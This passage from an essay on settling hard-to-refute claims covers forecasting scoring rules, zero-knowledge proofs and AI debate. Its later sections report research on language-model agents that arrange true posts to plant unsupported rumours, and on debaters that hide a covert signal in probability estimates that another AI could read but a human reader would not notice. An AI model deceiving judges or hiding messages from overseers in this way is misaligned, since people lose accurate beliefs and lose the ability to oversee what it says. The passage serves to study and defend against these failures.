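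The best remedy is a formal proof of a narrower claim, such as the absence of memory errors. Where no proof is available, a claimant can report how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and the search finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of finding an existing flaw, the judge's estimate should fall to about 9%. If it had only a 1% chance, the estimate should fall to just 49.7%. The claimant can estimate the search's success rate by planting flaws and counting how many the searchers find, but a deliberately hidden flaw may be much harder to find than the planted ones.

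Random tests can show only that failures are rare. That may be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who needs only one input that makes the program fail and won't choose it at random.

### Forecasts that nobody can settle in time

A consultant who forecasts a catastrophe by 2100 will have spent the fee long before anyone knows whether the forecast was right, and will probably have died by then.

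For nearer events, a scoring rule can make honesty the best policy. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability r pays a penalty of (1 − r)² if it happens and r² if it doesn't. If the forecaster privately believes the probability is b, the average penalty they expect is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals b. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 60%.

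The scoring rule works only if the forecaster cares about the score and somebody eventually calculates it. At 5% interest, a prize of £1,000 payable in 75 years is worth about £26 today, so a small fee for an alarming forecast can outweigh it. Prizes can also undermine the rule for short-range forecasts. Many tournaments give the prize to whoever has the best total score, so contestants who want to finish first may improve their chances by reporting a forecast they don't believe. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that this problem still matters over a large number of events, although organisers used to assume it made little difference.

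For now, a good record on short-range forecasts is little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers a 2022 tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on threats such as pandemics and AI, and others were "superforecasters", who have strong records in earlier tournaments. After 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, the institute compared forecasters' accuracy with their beliefs about risks up to 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This is partly because most of the forecasts cannot be scored yet, and individual forecasters had not beaten a simple extrapolation of current trends.

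Even a long record of settled forecasts may not show that a forecaster knows anything. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. In *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved more generally that someone who knows nothing about the subject but knows how the test works can pass many of the tests that a genuine expert would almost certainly pass.

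Comparing two forecasters makes it easier to expose an ignorant one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. Suppose one says every day that the chance of rain is 80% and the other says 50%. If it rains on 8 of the first 10 days, that result is about 7 times as likely under the first forecaster's figures as under the second's. If it rains on 80 of 100 days, the result is more than 200 million times as likely. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that a test of this kind can fail only when the ignorant forecaster's figures are close to the informed one's. But the test still needs many outcomes, and a forecast for the year 2100 provides only one.

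### Evidence that only the claimant holds

A claimant who says "our unpublished trial shows that it works" gives a challenger nothing to examine, but an AI judge may still believe the claim. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested language models with fabricated evidence that was hard to disprove, such as invented expert statements and supposed leaks. The models' belief in false claims rose by 93% on average. In one example, belief rose from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale, although contradictory facts were readily available.

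Some claimants have a good reason to keep evidence private. An employee may not want to show medical records to an employer who only needs to know whether the employee is fit to work at heights. A drug company may want to convince a partner that a molecule works without revealing its structure. Cryptographers have a tool for this called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a judge that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A company can use one to prove which language model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret.

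That works because a program can do all the checking. In October 2026 Chiesa and colleagues proved that no such method works for every claim that depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose a drug company could convince a partner that its molecule passes every test without revealing the molecule. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send. The partner could catch the cheat only by asking the laboratory to test that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Any method that lets the partner catch cheats must therefore also reveal an honest company's molecule.

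The proof assumes the outside source's answers are like independent coin tosses, so nobody can predict a result without asking for it. Real tests are more predictable. A chemist can often guess how a molecule will behave from similar molecules, so there may be private methods for particular kinds of claim. The result holds even if the judge is allowed to spend far longer checking than the original computation took, and even if the judge is allowed to learn part of the secret, as long as they can't recover all of it.

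Debate does not solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the claimant knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as the drug company's partner.

Chiesa and colleagues also offer a remedy. The laboratory digitally signs each result, and the company uses an ordinary zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds signed results for a molecule that passed every test. The partner can check this without seeing the molecule or contacting the laboratory. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and the partner must trust it to sign only genuine results and to guard its signing key. This is often worthwhile because a laboratory with many customers has more to lose from one false result than a company with one drug. The contract should also ensure that the tested sample is the drug the company intends to sell.

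A judge should give private evidence very little weight when nobody independent can vouch for it. Refusing to show the evidence counts against a claimant only if the judge knows it exists, as when a buyer knows that a seller is withholding a certificate.

### Value, taste and strategy

Two critics can agree on every fact about a novel and still disagree about whether it is good, and neither can name a discovery that would make the other concede. Claims about business strategy are similarly hard to refute. A company that expands into Brazil never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed at home, so an adviser who recommended the move can always say that staying would have been worse.

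Debate can still help because these judgements usually rest on facts. An adviser who recommends Brazil may assume that the company can get a licence within six months. If the process takes two years, the opposing adviser has an incentive to say so, and the judge can look it up. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, a passport decided the question, so no one had to prove that Alaska is better than Bali. Someone who asks for a restaurant recommendation knows their own taste best, so they can reject a steakhouse once the other debater mentions that it has no vegetarian dishes.

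The case against debate concerns questions that remain once the facts are settled. If two plans differ only in how much risk the owners should accept, nothing favours the better side, and training debaters to win will reward whatever sways the judge. Even in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the researchers noticed because they had the right answers. Questions of taste have no answer key, so the same thing could happen without anyone being able to measure it.

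Debate is therefore worth using for strategy, where a decision may depend on a dozen facts, but risky for training a model's taste. A judge can limit the role of persuasion by writing down beforehand what matters and how much. An adviser can then be wrong about whether a plan meets those aims. But debaters may try to influence the choice of aims instead, and people often learn what they want only by hearing the arguments.

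Payment schemes can encourage people to report honestly what they like. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) reviews several, including the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004. Suppose a publisher asks readers whether they enjoyed a novel and what share of the other readers will say yes. An answer earns more if it proves more common than the readers predicted. Someone who disliked the book will tend to think that dislike is more common than others expect, so admitting it should earn them more. In theory this makes honesty an equilibrium, but experiments with such schemes have had mixed results. Even a perfect scheme would establish only that readers enjoyed the novel, not that it is good.

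### Misleading with true statements

A claimant can also deceive without saying anything false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker knows to be false, and deception as causing false beliefs for some purpose other than truth. Someone can therefore deceive by leaving things out or by putting true statements in a suggestive order. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the extreme case as a set of true pieces of evidence that together make a fabricated explanation more believable than the real one. Because each piece is true, a challenger can't expose the deception by checking them one at a time.

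In November 2026 the same group measured how well this works on language models (Hu, He and colleagues, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*). They had AI agents select and arrange factual material about six news events so that it suggested a rumour without stating it. In one case, posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet outside the offices of *Charlie Hebdo* when the 2015 attack began, and later posts reported his death. A model that had been 92% confident in its reading of the posts concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had said.

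Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours in the experiment. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted, or when another model reviewed their reports alongside the posts. The copies had all read the same posts and drawn the same unsupported conclusion, so their agreement added no evidence. Arrangement had a large effect. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent with one prompt. A rumour can turn out to be true, so these figures show how often models accepted unsupported claims, not how often they accepted false ones.

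Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the conclusion. Giving the models its findings raised their decision accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The monitor works best for claims about a single fact, such as a number or a name. It may also flag sound conclusions that follow from several posts together but don't appear in any one of them.

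A simpler remedy, when the judge can question the speaker, is to ask for the conclusion outright. If the speaker says that Merabet died first, a challenger can demand evidence, and if the speaker declines to say so, the judge knows not to infer it. An opponent can also supply what the speaker left out. Both remedies depend on somebody noticing that the true statements suggest more than they say.

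Debaters can also use honest arguments to convey a message on a subject that nobody is debating. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can win by showing that it is, using evidence chosen to hint at neglected maintenance. The verdict is right and every statement is accurate, but the judge may also form a view about who is to blame, which the opponent had no reason to contest.

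In doubly-efficient debate, Alice estimates a probability at each step of a long argument, and Bob may object to any estimate. Alice could signal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question by raising every estimate slightly for yes and lowering it slightly for no. In the version where errors accumulate least, she can shift each estimate by up to 1 part in 2,400 and change her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information she conveys grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, so with shifts this small she needs millions of steps to reveal most of the answer. A debate of a few hundred statements would convey very little this way. In an ordinary debate, the choice of evidence is probably the larger danger, and the theorem for doubly-efficient debate does not measure it.

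The result also concerns what someone could learn from a transcript rather than what a judge believes. A human reader would never notice such tiny nudges, but another AI system that knew the code could read them.

As a remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to a steady drift across many steps, since an honest debater's random errors would tend to cancel out. With a window of 256 steps, Bob can catch the largest constant nudge that was previously safe. Alice's chance of winning then falls to at most 1 in 150, compared with at least 3 in 5 if she reports honestly. Catching a nudge half as large takes a window four times as long, and the judge has to check the whole window instead of a single step. Alice could presumably alternate between raising and lowering her estimates in a prearranged pattern so that the average doesn't drift. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy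 they studied, not to guarantee that a transcript carries no message.

If the hint about maintenance could affect who pays for the bridge, it is safest to make it a separate question, with an opponent who has a reason to answer it.

### Changing what is claimed

The same approach can also work for some other failing claims. A designer replaces the claim with one that a challenger can refute, then has to check that the judge can still learn what they wanted to know from the new claim.

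Suppose a lender is considering a model that predicts which small businesses will default, and the seller claims to know the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster can often defend such a claim successfully. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) shows how to make it testable. The forecaster has to name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict sharply how often something will happen from then on. The seller might say that after a year of data it will predict the default rate for the following three years to within half a percentage point. The lender can then withhold the fee until it has counted the defaults.

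A genuine expert passes this test. Someone who knows nothing cannot safely name a date, because for all they know the rate will shift the day after. The new claim also gives the lender the accurate default rate it needs to set its prices. The method works only if the process has a pattern that a forecaster can learn and that then continues. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that no such test exists if the forecaster's theory can take any form, so the method would not help with a single event such as a war in 2100.

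*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which forecasters work in two separate groups and each predicts the other group's median forecast. The organisers can pay them within days, even for questions about the next century. In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, forecasters paid this way were as accurate as those paid for being right, and both did better than a group with no incentive to be accurate.

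When forecasters are scored on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, a wrong prediction is easy to refute, but everyone can collect the prize by agreeing on a bad answer. If they are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and all of them give a figure from a quick search, none of them gains by doing better research alone. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster who is known to work hard can prevent this, provided that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. A forecaster who has read something the others haven't also has a reason to ignore it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of the 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the same article, that team has a 99.5% chance of finding it.

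Srinivasan and colleagues' proposed self-resolving market handles private information better. Forecasters report in turn, after seeing the earlier forecasts, until the market stops at a random point. It pays most of them for moving the forecast towards the final one, and gives the last few a flat fee. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the forecasters start from the same assumptions and their information is independent given the truth. That independence would fail if they all relied on the same mistaken study, and the market would then pay them for repeating its mistake.

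With either method, a judge who wants to know about 2100 still has to decide whether the forecasters know anything about it. Karger and colleagues rely on people with strong track records, but in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy did not help identify whose long-range forecasts to trust.
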